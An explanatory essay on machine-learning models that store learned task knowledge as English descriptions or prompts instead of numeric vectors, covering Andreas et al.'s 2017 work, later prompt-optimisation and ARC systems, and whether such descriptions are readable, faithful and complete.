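# Are Models That Store What They Learn in Words Easier to Inspect Than Models That Store It in Vectors?

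## What does it mean to describe a learned model in words instead of a vector?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable settings, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does a task well. The parameters are almost always numbers. In a language-parameterized model, some of them are words. The model stores part of what it has learned as an English sentence, and a neural network converts that sentence into behaviour. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) proposed this design and argued that it makes models more accurate and easier for people to interpret.

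A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a picture, and returns a label. A policy is a model that takes what an agent observes at each moment and returns an action, such as a step to the left. Both are usually neural networks, which multiply and combine the input values using parameters called weights, often millions of them. To train a classifier, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and an algorithm makes small changes to the weights to reduce it. For a policy, the algorithm usually changes the weights to increase a reward instead.

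This works well with plenty of examples. With only five or ten (few-shot learning), a network with many free weights can overfit, meaning that it fits every example by relying on coincidences in them and then fails on the next input. The usual remedy is to reuse what was learned from other tasks. Engineers split the parameters into a large set of weights that all tasks share and a small set that belongs to one task. They train the shared weights for a long time on many related tasks, then keep them fixed for each new task, so the learner has to find only the small set.

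### The same concept as 512 numbers and as seven words

One of the visual concepts in Andreas and colleagues' paper is "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". The learner isn't told what the concept is. It sees four pictures that fit the concept, each with a few irrelevant shapes, and has to decide whether a fifth fits too.

Call the shared weights η and the task-specific parameters θ. Training on 9,000 earlier tasks of the same type has given the network a way to turn any picture x into a list of numbers, rep(x), that captures something about the colours, shapes and positions in it. For the new task, the standard approach keeps η fixed and looks for the θ that minimises the total loss on the examples:

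Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η, θ), yⱼ)

Here f is the model, yⱼ is the correct label for picture xⱼ, and L is the loss. In the version that Andreas and colleagues built for comparison, θ is a list of 512 numbers, and the model's score for a picture is σ(θ · rep(x)). That is, the model multiplies each entry of θ by the matching entry of rep(x), adds up the products, and squashes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The list θ is a task vector. Printed out, it might begin 0.31, −1.07, 0.02 and go on like that for another 509 entries. It may well pick out blue shapes near yellow triangles, but no entry has the label "blue" or "near" on it. (Researchers do have tools for getting meaning out of such lists, which come up much later.)

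The alternative replaces θ with a description w, in this case the string "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". The score becomes σ(encode(w) · rep(x)), where "encode" is a network that reads w word by word and produces a list of numbers. The encoder and the picture network together form the interpreter, which turns a description and an input into an output. To learn a new concept, the system tries candidate strings and keeps the one whose scores best fit the examples.

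The two formulas are nearly the same. The second model still multiplies one list of numbers by another, and its shared weights are as opaque as before. The difference is in what the learner can choose. It can make small changes to any of the 512 entries in a task vector, but it can change a description only by picking a different sentence, which then determines the whole list of numbers.

This restriction is severe. The captions in the shapes dataset use a vocabulary of 30 words, average about 12 words in length, and come in 2,643 distinct versions. Picking one of them takes a little over 11 bits of information, while storing 512 numbers at the usual 32 bits each takes 16,384. With so few options, a learner can fit far fewer accidental patterns. Andreas and colleagues also expected the remaining options to be good ones, because people have shaped language around the distinctions they find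 useful. "Left of the circle" is easy to express, while their example of something awkward to express is "mean saturation of the first five pixels in the third column", which people are also unlikely to want a classifier for.

### What the 2017 paper claimed

The paper's introduction claims that its method produces models "both more accurate and more interpretable than direct approaches to few-shot learning". It also says that the inferred descriptions give "an interpretable debugging signal" when they are wrong, and likens the method to letting a model "think out loud". The conclusion makes a narrower claim about reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error. It says that sampling in the space of language limits exploration to behaviours "likely a priori to be goal-directed and interpretable".

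The setting for that sentence is a treasure hunt on a small two-dimensional map. The treasure always lies at the same offset from some landmark, for instance one square to the left of the triangle, and the agent knows neither the offset nor the landmark. If the agent explores by adding randomness to its actions or its weights, it mostly does nonsensical things. If it instead samples a random description, such as "reach cell below the circle", it heads for a specific place. That place is probably wrong, but digging there tests a hypothesis about where the treasure is.

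"Goal-directed" and "interpretable" are separate properties, and the argument supports the first much better than the second. An agent is goal-directed if it travels somewhere and acts instead of dithering. Interpretability also depends on whether a person can understand the agent. Suppose an agent went straight to the square on the right of the star every time its description named the square on the left. Its behaviour would be fully goal-directed, but anyone who relied on the description would misjudge it. An agent that carried out "turn around on the spot" would be easy to understand but would never find anything.

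The words "a priori" also limit the claim about exploration to what can be expected of a sampled description before the agent has tried it. In the treasure hunt, the agent then takes the best-scoring description and keeps adjusting the policy for the task without changing the description. The claim doesn't cover the final policy.

The paper measured performance: the percentage of correct labels for pictures, the percentage of exactly correct strings in a text-editing task, and average reward in the treasure hunt. On the pictures, the language-based learner labelled 70% of the test cases correctly and the task-vector version 59%, where guessing would give 50%. People wrote descriptions for two of the three datasets (a grammar generated the captions for the shapes), but the paper did not test whether people could use the descriptions that the model inferred. Its evidence for interpretability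 is a set of examples that readers can inspect, which the authors say they did not cherry-pick.

In one puzzling example, the true concept was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse", but the system inferred "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" and still labelled the new picture correctly. Perhaps the pictures happened to fit both sentences, or the network gave little weight to the word "semicircle", or it was right by chance. The accuracy score is the same in each case. Andreas and colleagues noted that accuracy on this task was high even though the inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones.

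Researchers have since applied the idea well beyond small networks and coloured shapes. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt of a large language model as its parameters. The model's weights stay frozen while a second language model looks at the errors and rewrites the prompt, and the paper calls the result "fully interpretable". *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for statistical models, describing a cluster of texts with a parameter such as "discusses COVID" instead of a high-dimensional average. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), AI agents save lessons from past attempts in written playbooks, and the paper lists interpretability for users and developers among the advantages of storing knowledge this way. These systems are much more capable than the 2017 ones,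 but the evidence has a similar gap. Xiao and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays and suggested that medical professionals could validate the text it learned. Their experiment measured the classifier's accuracy and did not test whether professionals could do this.

### Readable, faithful, complete

It is hard to test whether a model is "interpretable" without a more specific definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers used the word for several different properties, and argued that any claim about interpretability should first fix a definition. One possible definition is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No neural interpreter comes close to meeting this definition. Another is decomposability, which means that every input, parameter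 and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A description in words provides such an explanation for the task-specific part of the model, but not for the shared weights.

Lipton's paper also points to an advantage of descriptions. Many systems that explain themselves do so after the fact. One network acts, and another learns to produce the sort of commentary a human player would give. That commentary can sound plausible but have little to do with why the agent acted. A description comes before the decision, and the interpreter computes its output from it, so changing the description can change the output. This seems like the best reason to expect language-parameterized models to be easier to inspect, though it doesn't guarantee that the network uses the words the way a reader would. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable"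 is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of language models whose weights appear to show which input words mattered. Many researchers took those weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them.

We can split inspectability into three properties and test each separately. A description is *readable* if a person can understand it and use it to do something better. It is *faithful* if the model behaves as the words describe, taken in their ordinary meaning. It is *complete* if it includes everything specific to the task that affects the model's decision.

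A description can be readable without being faithful. Suppose a classifier has learned the description "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and a technician named Dana has to sort a box of pictures by the same rule. Dana understands the sentence at once and sorts faster than with the four example pictures alone, so the description is readable. But in the interpreter's training data, things described as "near" a triangle were nearly always to its left, and the interpreter has learned to treat "near" as "just to the left of". Dana accepts a picture with a blue square just to the right of a yellow triangle, but the classifier rejects it, so the description is unfaithful. It may still be complete, because the mistake is in the shared weights and would affect every task that used the word "near".

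Readability depends on the reader, so testing it requires people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes several ways to do this. In the most demanding, experts use the explanation in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a simpler test, forward simulation, lay people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Researchers can also measure a proxy such as brevity without human subjects, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly once human experiments have validated the type of model. People making claims about language-parameterized models have tended to assume that descriptions in English don't need this validation.

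That assumption looks doubtful once descriptions get long. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, two groups of points lay on either side of a vertical line, and the first update to the prompt found that line. Further training turned the prompt into a very deep decision tree, still written entirely in words. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that scored 66.7% on a benchmark when its stored text had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments). After a language model cut the text to 122 tokens, short enough for a person to take in at a glance, the score dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent got with no stored text at all. In Dana's case, a description might list three thousand permitted arrangements of shapes, one clause each. Even if the classifier obeyed every clause, making the description faithful and complete, Dana would be better off with the four pictures.

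Faithfulness needs a different kind of evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people are bad judges of it because they tend to judge whether an explanation is plausible, and that better performance by users doesn't establish it either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had no connection to the model's reasoning. A successful user study therefore shows that a description is useful, but not that the model follows it. A more direct check for descriptions is to change a word, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes as the ordinary meaning requires. With computer-generated shapes, a program can work out the right answer, so no human judge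 is needed. The result will usually be a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg say it should be. For example, an interpreter might handle "blue" reliably but not "near".

Forward simulation, in which people use the description to predict the model's outputs, tests readability and faithfulness together. If their predictions are accurate, the description is probably readable and fairly faithful on those inputs. If not, it's unclear from the experiment alone whether people misunderstood the description or the model's behavior doesn't match it.

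Completeness concerns what the description leaves out. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate a system's behaviour in more situations. They point out that a neural network always has a perfectly complete explanation, a list of all its operations and parameters, but nobody could use it. The standard here is lower because it covers only information specific to the task. The picture classifier from 2017 seems to do well by this standard, because its four examples can influence the decision only through the choice of sentence.

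Suppose Dana's classifier has a repaired interpreter that understands "near", and an engineer supplements the description with a short list of numbers, learned from the four examples, that determine how near is near enough. The classifier's output still matches the description in every clear case, so the description remains faithful, but the borderline cases depend on task-specific information that Dana can't see. Engineers build models like this. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) discusses image classifiers that first score named concepts, such as black wings, and then predict a bird's species from the scores. Some of them include a bypass, a channel that carries unlabelled information around the concepts, because the list of concepts is rarely sufficient and accuracy can fall sharply without the bypass.

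People notice when an explanation leaves something out. Kulesza and colleagues studied explanations of a recommendation system, varying how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. Complete explanations that contained errors helped participants understand the system better but made them trust it less.

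## How does a learner search for the right description?

A system that stores what it learns as a sentence must first find that sentence, and gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights, doesn't work on text. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount, then it adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Replacing "left" with "right" or "above" isn't a tiny change, so a gradient doesn't reliably predict its effect on the loss.

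Engineers can avoid this problem by adjusting the numbers that the network uses internally to represent words, a technique called soft prompt tuning. But *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes tiny changes to numbers instead of revisions that a person could interpret, so the learner ends up with a task vector again. Trying every possible string isn't practical either. Even the 30-word vocabulary of the shapes captions allows about 5 × 10¹⁷ twelve-word strings, nearly all of them gibberish.

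Andreas and colleagues searched by guessing and checking. A proposal model looks at the examples and guesses some descriptions, and the interpreter checks how well each one fits. The idea came from program synthesis, the study of software that writes programs from examples, where a network had learned to suggest programs to test.

### Two networks and three objectives

Both networks learn from earlier tasks that come with descriptions. Say that task i has inputs xᵢⱼ, correct outputs yᵢⱼ and a description wᵢ. Training the interpreter f means finding the shared weights η that minimise its total loss over all these tasks:

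Σᵢ Σⱼ L(f(xᵢⱼ; η, wᵢ), yᵢⱼ)

The descriptions of the old tasks are already known, so the algorithm only has to find η, and gradient descent can do this because η consists of ordinary numbers. With task vectors, the algorithm would have to find η and a separate vector for every old task at the same time.

The proposal model q works in the opposite direction, from examples to a description. Training looks for the weights λ that maximise

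Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | xᵢ₁, yᵢ₁, …, xᵢₙ, yᵢₙ; λ)

where q(w | …) is the probability that the model gives to description w after processing the examples. The sum is high when the model gives a high probability to the descriptions that actually came with the tasks. For pictures, the result is essentially an image captioner that writes one caption for four pictures. It averages their four lists rep(x) and generates words one at a time from the average. (In the treasure hunt the agent has no examples at the start, so its proposal model generates descriptions from nothing.)

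Then a new task arrives, with examples but no description. The system leaves η and λ alone and looks for the string w that minimises

Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ)

This is the formula for fitting a task vector, with w in place of θ. The system solves it approximately by drawing a fixed number of strings from the proposal model (10 for the pictures and 100 for the text-editing task), computing the sum for each, and keeping the string with the lowest sum. To handle a new input x, it computes f(x; η, w) with that string.

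### Three candidates and four pictures

Suppose the proposal model has produced three candidate descriptions for the four pictures of a blue shape near a yellow triangle. All four pictures are examples of the concept, so the loss for each one is −ln p, where p is the interpreter's probability that the picture fits the description. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, while 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

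| Candidate description | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a blue shape is near a yellow triangle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| a blue square is near a yellow triangle | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.51 |
| a blue shape is to the left of a yellow triangle | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.04 |

The description with "square" gets the highest score on three of the pictures, which happen to show blue squares. Picture 4 shows a blue circle, and that mismatch adds 2.30 to the loss, so the system keeps "a blue shape is near a yellow triangle". If the fifth picture shows a blue circle next to a yellow triangle, the interpreter might now give it 0.85 and accept it, but would have rejected it if the description had included "square".

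One weakness of this procedure is that the loss doesn't penalise a description for being too broad, because every example fits the concept. "A shape is near another shape" might get 0.99 on all four pictures, and it would then win with a total loss of only 0.04. The method relies on the proposal model not to suggest such broad descriptions. It mostly won't, because it imitates the captions of earlier tasks, which identify objects by colour, shape or both.

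The interpreter alone determines how well each sentence scores. Suppose it treats "near" as "just to the left of", like the one that misled Dana, and the blue shape is on the right in two of the pictures. The correct sentence then gets a poor score, and the search chooses another sentence that scores better with this interpreter. So the search finds the words that work best with a particular network, and these are the right words in English only to the extent that the network has learned English properly.

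### Results on pictures and text

Besides its 9,000 earlier tasks, the picture experiment had 1,000 each for validation (choosing settings) and testing. The text-editing experiment had 3,000 earlier tasks and 500 each for validation and testing. In a text-editing task, the learner gets five words and their altered versions, such as "pouching" and "punuching", and has to alter a sixth word by the same rule. Andreas and colleagues generated the rules at random and paid people online to explain them. Each person had to alter a sixth word correctly before writing an explanation, but some still wrote things like "I have no idea". The interpreter for this task reads the word and the description and writes the new word letter by letter.

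They compared the method with three others. Multitask learning fits a task vector to the examples. Their version of meta-learning skips the fitting. For pictures, it averages the four lists rep(x) and multiplies the average by the list for the new picture. The third method is the same meta-learner, also trained to predict the description of each task, but it doesn't use descriptions after training. That comparison matters because language might help simply by teaching the network what to pay attention to, in which case there would be no need to store anything as a sentence.

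| Method | Pictures, % correct | Text editing, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, or copying the word unchanged | 50 | 18 |
| Multitask learning (task vector) | 59 | 50 |
| Meta-learning | 64 | 62 |
| Meta-learning with description exercise | 64 | 59 |
| Description found by search | 70 | 76 |
| True description supplied | 78 | not reported |

The language-based learner's advantage is large on text editing but smaller on pictures, where part of it may come from language in training rather than from the stored sentence. On the half of the picture validation tasks whose concepts had not appeared in earlier tasks, the task-vector model scored 49%, no better than guessing, and ordinary meta-learning scored 62%. Meta-learning with the description exercise scored 69%, and the language-based learner scored 72%. With only about 500 problems in that half, chance could easily produce a three-point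 gap. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, later built a rival method that uses language in training but drops the description at test time.

In the last row of the table, the picture classifier was given the true description and was still wrong 22% of the time. Those mistakes come from the interpreter and the picture network, so a person who checked the description would find nothing wrong with it. Accuracy was another 8 points lower when the learner had to search for the description.

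On text editing, the researchers also varied the number of candidate descriptions. With only the proposal model's best guess, validation accuracy was 66%, the same as ordinary meta-learning with no description. With 100 candidates, it was 80%. So the whole advantage over meta-learning came from trying many descriptions and checking them against the examples.

More surprisingly, the descriptions found by search did better than those people had written, which scored 75%. Andreas and colleagues suggested that the model was better than their annotators at generalising from the examples. The blank or careless explanations must account for some of the gap. The search may also have done better because it selects sentences that suit this interpreter, which people have no way of doing.

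They also replaced the English with regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text. Learned regular expressions scored 76% when a network interpreted them and 90% when an ordinary program executed them exactly. In one test case, the system correctly inferred "change all o to u n" for the rule that turned "pouching" into "punuching", but the network interpreting it changed "regulation" to "regulatinun" instead of "regulatiunn".

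### Language models in both roles

In 2017 the researchers needed thousands of described tasks to train an interpreter and a proposal model. A large language model can already write descriptions and follow them, so it can fill both roles without further training.

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English for each puzzle, condensed them to 8, and wrote 8 Python programs for each of those. The system ran the programs on the example pairs, and GPT-4 could revise them up to three times using the errors. The system then used a program that reproduced all the examples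 or, failing that, the one that reproduced the most.

On 100 puzzles, GPT-4 got 17% right when it answered directly, 23% when it wrote programs without English hypotheses, and 30% with the full procedure. Accuracy rose to 33% when a person picked out a correct hypothesis from the 64, and to 45% when people wrote the hypotheses. The English step helped less on tasks that are easy to program. On 89 text-editing problems, similar to the ones from 2017, GPT-4 solved 94.3% with or without it.

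In the most informative comparison, GPT-4 had to apply the English hypothesis itself, without a program, and it got only 19% right even when a person had written the hypothesis. GPT-4 in 2023 wrote a correct rule for 49 of the 100 puzzles, but it was poor at applying rules. Python made up for this because a computer executes it exactly. Programs also rarely fit the examples by coincidence. Wang and colleagues saw only one program that passed all the examples and then failed the test.

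At the end of the search, a person can read both an English hypothesis and the program written from it, but the program is the more reliable record of what the system learned. One of the condensed hypotheses was to expand or duplicate the coloured shapes "according to the specified pattern", but it didn't specify a pattern. The program was still correct, since GPT-4 also had the example grids when it wrote the code and could get the missing details from them. The English gives an idea of what the program is for, but anyone who wants to know what the system will do has to read the program.

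Two years later, models had become better at following written instructions. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that evolves instructions in plain English. Berman had earlier set a record on the original puzzles with a system that evolved Python functions. But the rules in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, are often awkward to express in code, and the programs were long and broke easily. In the new system, xAI's Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 follow each set on the example grids, and the set's score is the number of grids they get right, with partial credit for correct cells. If no set is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the best five after seeing where the grids it produced differed from the right answers. If that fails too, Grok-4 combines the five highest-scoring sets into five new ones, for a maximum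 of 40 candidates.

Berman's system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2025, then the record. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also lists a system by Eric Pang from the same month on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Pang's system evolved Python programs. It scored 26.0% and cost $476, compared with $3,648 for Berman's. ARC Prize classes both as refinement loops, which repeatedly revise a program in response to feedback, and it counts Berman's English instructions as a program.

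Berman's English instructions describe the whole transformation in words that anyone can follow. But the interpreter is again a large neural network, and the only evidence that it follows the instructions is that it got the example grids right. A Python program takes more skill to read, but it is certain to run as written.

Scores on the benchmark have since risen far above 29.4%, though not always through a search over descriptions. Imbue (2026), an AI company, reports that a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had reached 84.6% by February 2026. A model that answers directly doesn't have to produce a rule that people can read. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best team in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles.

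Some of the strongest systems still write their hypotheses down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects and revises their solutions. The same project scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games with no stated rules. There, each agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. The model's weights stay fixed during the test games, so whatever an agent learns about a game has to be in its files or its current working text. A person could read those files to see which ideas the agent kept and which it rejected.

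The 2017 method throws that information away, because it keeps only the best candidate. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, keep a pool of hypotheses instead, each with an English description and a Python implementation. The weight of a hypothesis h after examples e₁ to e_T follows Bayes' rule:

p(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ p(h) × p(e₁ | h) × … × p(e_T | h)

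The first factor, p(h), is higher for short English descriptions, and the others measure how well the Python matches the examples. When a new example arrives, a language model is given the whole pool and proposes revised hypotheses, and the formula reweights them.

If we treat the three candidates for the blue shape as equally likely beforehand, multiplying each one's four probabilities and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives 68% for "near", 20% for "to the left of" and 12% for "square". Someone who read only the most probable sentence would miss how much doubt remained. The system now bases its predictions on the whole pool, so no single sentence explains them.

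Piriyakulkij and colleagues built a model of how people learn and tested it on 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. Using five proposals from a language model for each new example, it predicted which rules people would find hard much better than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs. In this setting, at least, a language model's sensible guesses can replace a lot of search.

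### Prompts that improve with feedback

A description for an ARC puzzle covers one small task, but the same kind of search can also produce general instructions for a language model that has to answer many different questions. The GEPA method (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the prompts that give the best average score within a limited number of trial runs.

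GEPA differs from the 2017 method mainly in how it makes guesses. The older system draws all its candidates at once, so it can't use one candidate's failure to improve another. GEPA runs its current prompt on a few examples and collects the model's reasoning, the score and any comments from the evaluator, such as an error message. A language model uses this feedback to diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set.

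GEPA keeps any prompt that scores highest on at least one example, then discards those that another prompt matches or beats on every example. It picks the next prompt to revise at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on many examples. This is meant to avoid endlessly refining one strategy, which can happen if the search always revises the prompt with the best average. On four benchmarks, it raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best.

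One of the prompts was for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The prompt started as a single line telling the model to write the second query from the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA turned this into a page of advice. One piece of advice was that the second query should look for what the first document didn't cover, so if the summary is about a song and the question asks for the album, the query should target the album. A person can understand this advice and judge whether it is sensible, though optimised prompts aren't always this readable.

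With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, raised it to 48.9 and did better than GEPA on only one benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems. It used 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Agrawal and colleagues also gave the prompts developed on Qwen, unchanged, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, and its average rose by 9 points. This is some of the better evidence that learned text can have a meaning beyond the network it was tuned for, since a task vector made for one network would ordinarily be useless in another with different internal representations.

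People often compare the comments in such systems to gradients, since both indicate how to improve the parameters. In Vassilyev and colleagues' detailed version of the analogy, the written context replaces the parameters, a language model's diagnosis of a failure replaces the gradient, and an edit to the text replaces the small step. They call the analogy "functional, not formal". A diagnosis can be vague or wrong, whereas a gradient is exact for the examples it comes from. Some familiar problems with gradient training also carry over. If a system rewrites its instructions after every unusual failure, the instructions swing back and forth, and a fix for a new case can erase something that worked before.

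*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends GEPA to any text that a program can score, including prompts, computer code, rules for scheduling cloud servers and images stored as text. The scoring program can also return diagnostic information for the language model to read. In tests on three kinds of problem, the search improved four to six times faster with that information than with the score alone. For ARC puzzles, the system rewrote the code of an agent built on Google's Gemini Flash and raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 89.5%. A person can read the final code to learn the agent's general procedure for solving puzzles, but to find the rule behind a particular puzzle, they would have to look at what the agent produced while working on it.

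Finding good text can be much harder than following it. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) measured the two abilities separately, using two small language models that play text-based games. When people wrote a rule of 15 to 38 words for each type of game, the share of games the models completed rose from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could follow useful rules. But rules that the system derived from its own failed games gave no reliable improvement, even when it had step-by-step records. Instructions revised by GEPA scored 20.0%, against 18.8% for the original instructions, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.1 to +5.6 points. That interval doesn't rule out a respectable gain, and larger models might do better, since the same small models both played the games and wrote the revisions. A long game is also harder to learn from than a single question,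 because a loss at the end doesn't show which move caused it.

Ray and Goyal then read 32 of the learned rules and sorted them, which would be very difficult to do with task vectors. Only seven were sound strategies that a player could carry out. Nine were plausible but too general to be useful, and the other 16 were shortcuts or were wrong or malformed.

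## Does sampling descriptions produce goal-directed behaviour?

A learner with examples can check a description against them before relying on it. In the treasure hunt, the agent starts with no examples and has to walk somewhere and dig to learn anything, so the quality of its first guesses matters a great deal. Andreas, Klein and Levine expected guesses in language to be good, because most sentences that a proposal model produces describe something an agent might sensibly do.

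### Why random exploration is inefficient

An agent that learns by trial and error improves only if some of its attempts earn more reward than others, and random actions rarely produce a good attempt. Suppose the agent picks at random among five actions, four that move it and one that digs and ends the episode. On average it makes four moves before it digs. Many of those moves cancel out, so it typically ends up about two squares from where it started. If the treasure is ten squares away, the agent could dig thousands of holes without finding it.

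A network with random weights reacts consistently to what it observes, but its reactions have nothing to do with treasure. It might walk into the same edge of the map until the episode ends.

With a trained interpreter, the agent randomly chooses one sentence per attempt, and the interpreter handles the rest, such as walking around water. If the agent digs below the circle and finds nothing, that counts against "reach cell below the circle" on every other map of the same task.

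Sampling descriptions produces goal-directed behaviour only if the interpreter can carry out most of the sentences and the proposal model mostly generates sentences of the right kind. Language doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, "Describe the history of the circle" is good English but wouldn't help an agent that is looking for treasure.

### The treasure hunt

Andreas and colleagues adapted the treasure hunt from existing navigation tasks in which the agent only had to reach the goal square. An agent moving at random did so fairly often, so they added the rule that the agent must choose a square and dig, which ends the episode. This change penalises wandering and so favours the kind of agent they were proposing.

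The training set had 250 tasks, each with descriptions written by people and an expert policy that could already reach the treasure. The expert controlled the agent most of the time at first and less as training went on. Throughout, the interpreter learned to copy the expert's choice in every situation the agent encountered. This procedure, called DAgger, also trains a network to recover from its own mistakes. The proposal model learned to imitate the descriptions, which used 74 different words.

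For each of 50 new tasks, the system sampled 100 descriptions, tried each for ten episodes, and kept the one with the highest average reward. Success depends on how often the proposal model names the right place. If one description in 50 does, the chance that a sample of 100 includes a correct one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance falls to 18% if only one in 500 does.

Andreas and colleagues compared the language-based agent with two others. One, a multitask learner, had a task vector for each task instead of a description, learned from the same kind of expert demonstrations, and adapted to each new task by trial and error. The other learned every task from scratch. The language-based agent earned little reward while it was trying out descriptions, because most of them were wrong. Once it settled on one, its average reward quickly rose above the multitask learner's but stayed below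 the maximum of 3. The researchers suspected that the interpreter had overfitted to the training maps. Training the policy further brought the reward closer to the maximum.

The paper shows six of the descriptions the system chose, and all six name the same place as the human description. For example, the human description "reach square one right of triangle" became "reach cell to the right of the triangle". On the picture task, the inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones. The difference is probably due to the scoring, because a wrong caption can fit four pictures by luck, while an agent that follows a wrong description digs in the wrong square on many maps.

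The method worked, but it's less clear that language was the reason. Andreas and colleagues point out that the descriptions make it obvious that tasks differ in their landmarks and offsets, while nothing in the agent's observations or actions suggests this. A proposal model trained on those descriptions will rarely generate any other kind of description. The interpreter learned to walk around water by copying experts. The agent explored purposefully in large part because people had already given it 250 examples of the kind of goal to pursue.

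The multitask learner also had demonstrations, so demonstrations can't explain the whole difference. But the language-based agent tried 100 complete behaviours and kept the best, while the multitask learner gradually adjusted its policy. A closer comparison would have sampled from the 250 task vectors learned in training, each of which already sends the agent to a particular kind of place. Andreas and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so the gain might come from the words or just from sampling whole behaviours that the network can already produce.

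Words may still have an advantage because their parts can be recombined. A proposal model that has learned from "left of the circle" and "below the star" can produce "below the circle", which the interpreter may well handle correctly. Stored vectors have no obvious parts to recombine. An experiment with a strategy game tested a similar idea.

### Instructions for a whole army

One description is enough for a treasure hunt because the goal never changes, but longer tasks need a series of descriptions. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) divides the work between two networks. An instructor generates an English command from the state of the game, and an executor turns the command into actions.

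The game is a version of MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. Each player sees only part of the map and must gather resources, construct buildings, train an army and attack the opponent's base. Each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others, so planning helps a player more than precise control of individual soldiers.

Hu and colleagues got their training data from pairs of people playing against simple programs. One person wrote instructions, and only the other could control the game. That second person was told to follow the instructions rather than try to win. The pairs played 5,392 games and produced 76,045 instructions, about two thirds of them unique. Each instruction led to about seven actions on average. Some instructions were simple, such as "build 3 dragons", and others were conditional, such as "If attacked retreat south".

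One network learned to imitate the human instructors, and the other learned to imitate the human executors. The instructor network picked from the 500 most common instructions, and the executor network chose an action for each unit based on the five most recent instructions. The opponent was a network that imitated the players' actions without using instructions. Hu and colleagues also varied how the executor network processed an instruction.

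| How the executor represents an instruction | Wins, % | Losses, % | Draws, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions (plays a copy of itself) | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
| An arbitrary code for each instruction | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
| The words, ignoring their order | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| The words in order | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

The executor in the second row has a separate learned vector for each instruction, so it can't use the words that "build 3 dragons" and "build 2 dragons" have in common. It still gets about half of the improvement in wins. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from planning before acting, which doesn't require words. The other half comes from the executor applying what it learned about a word in one instruction to other instructions that contain it.

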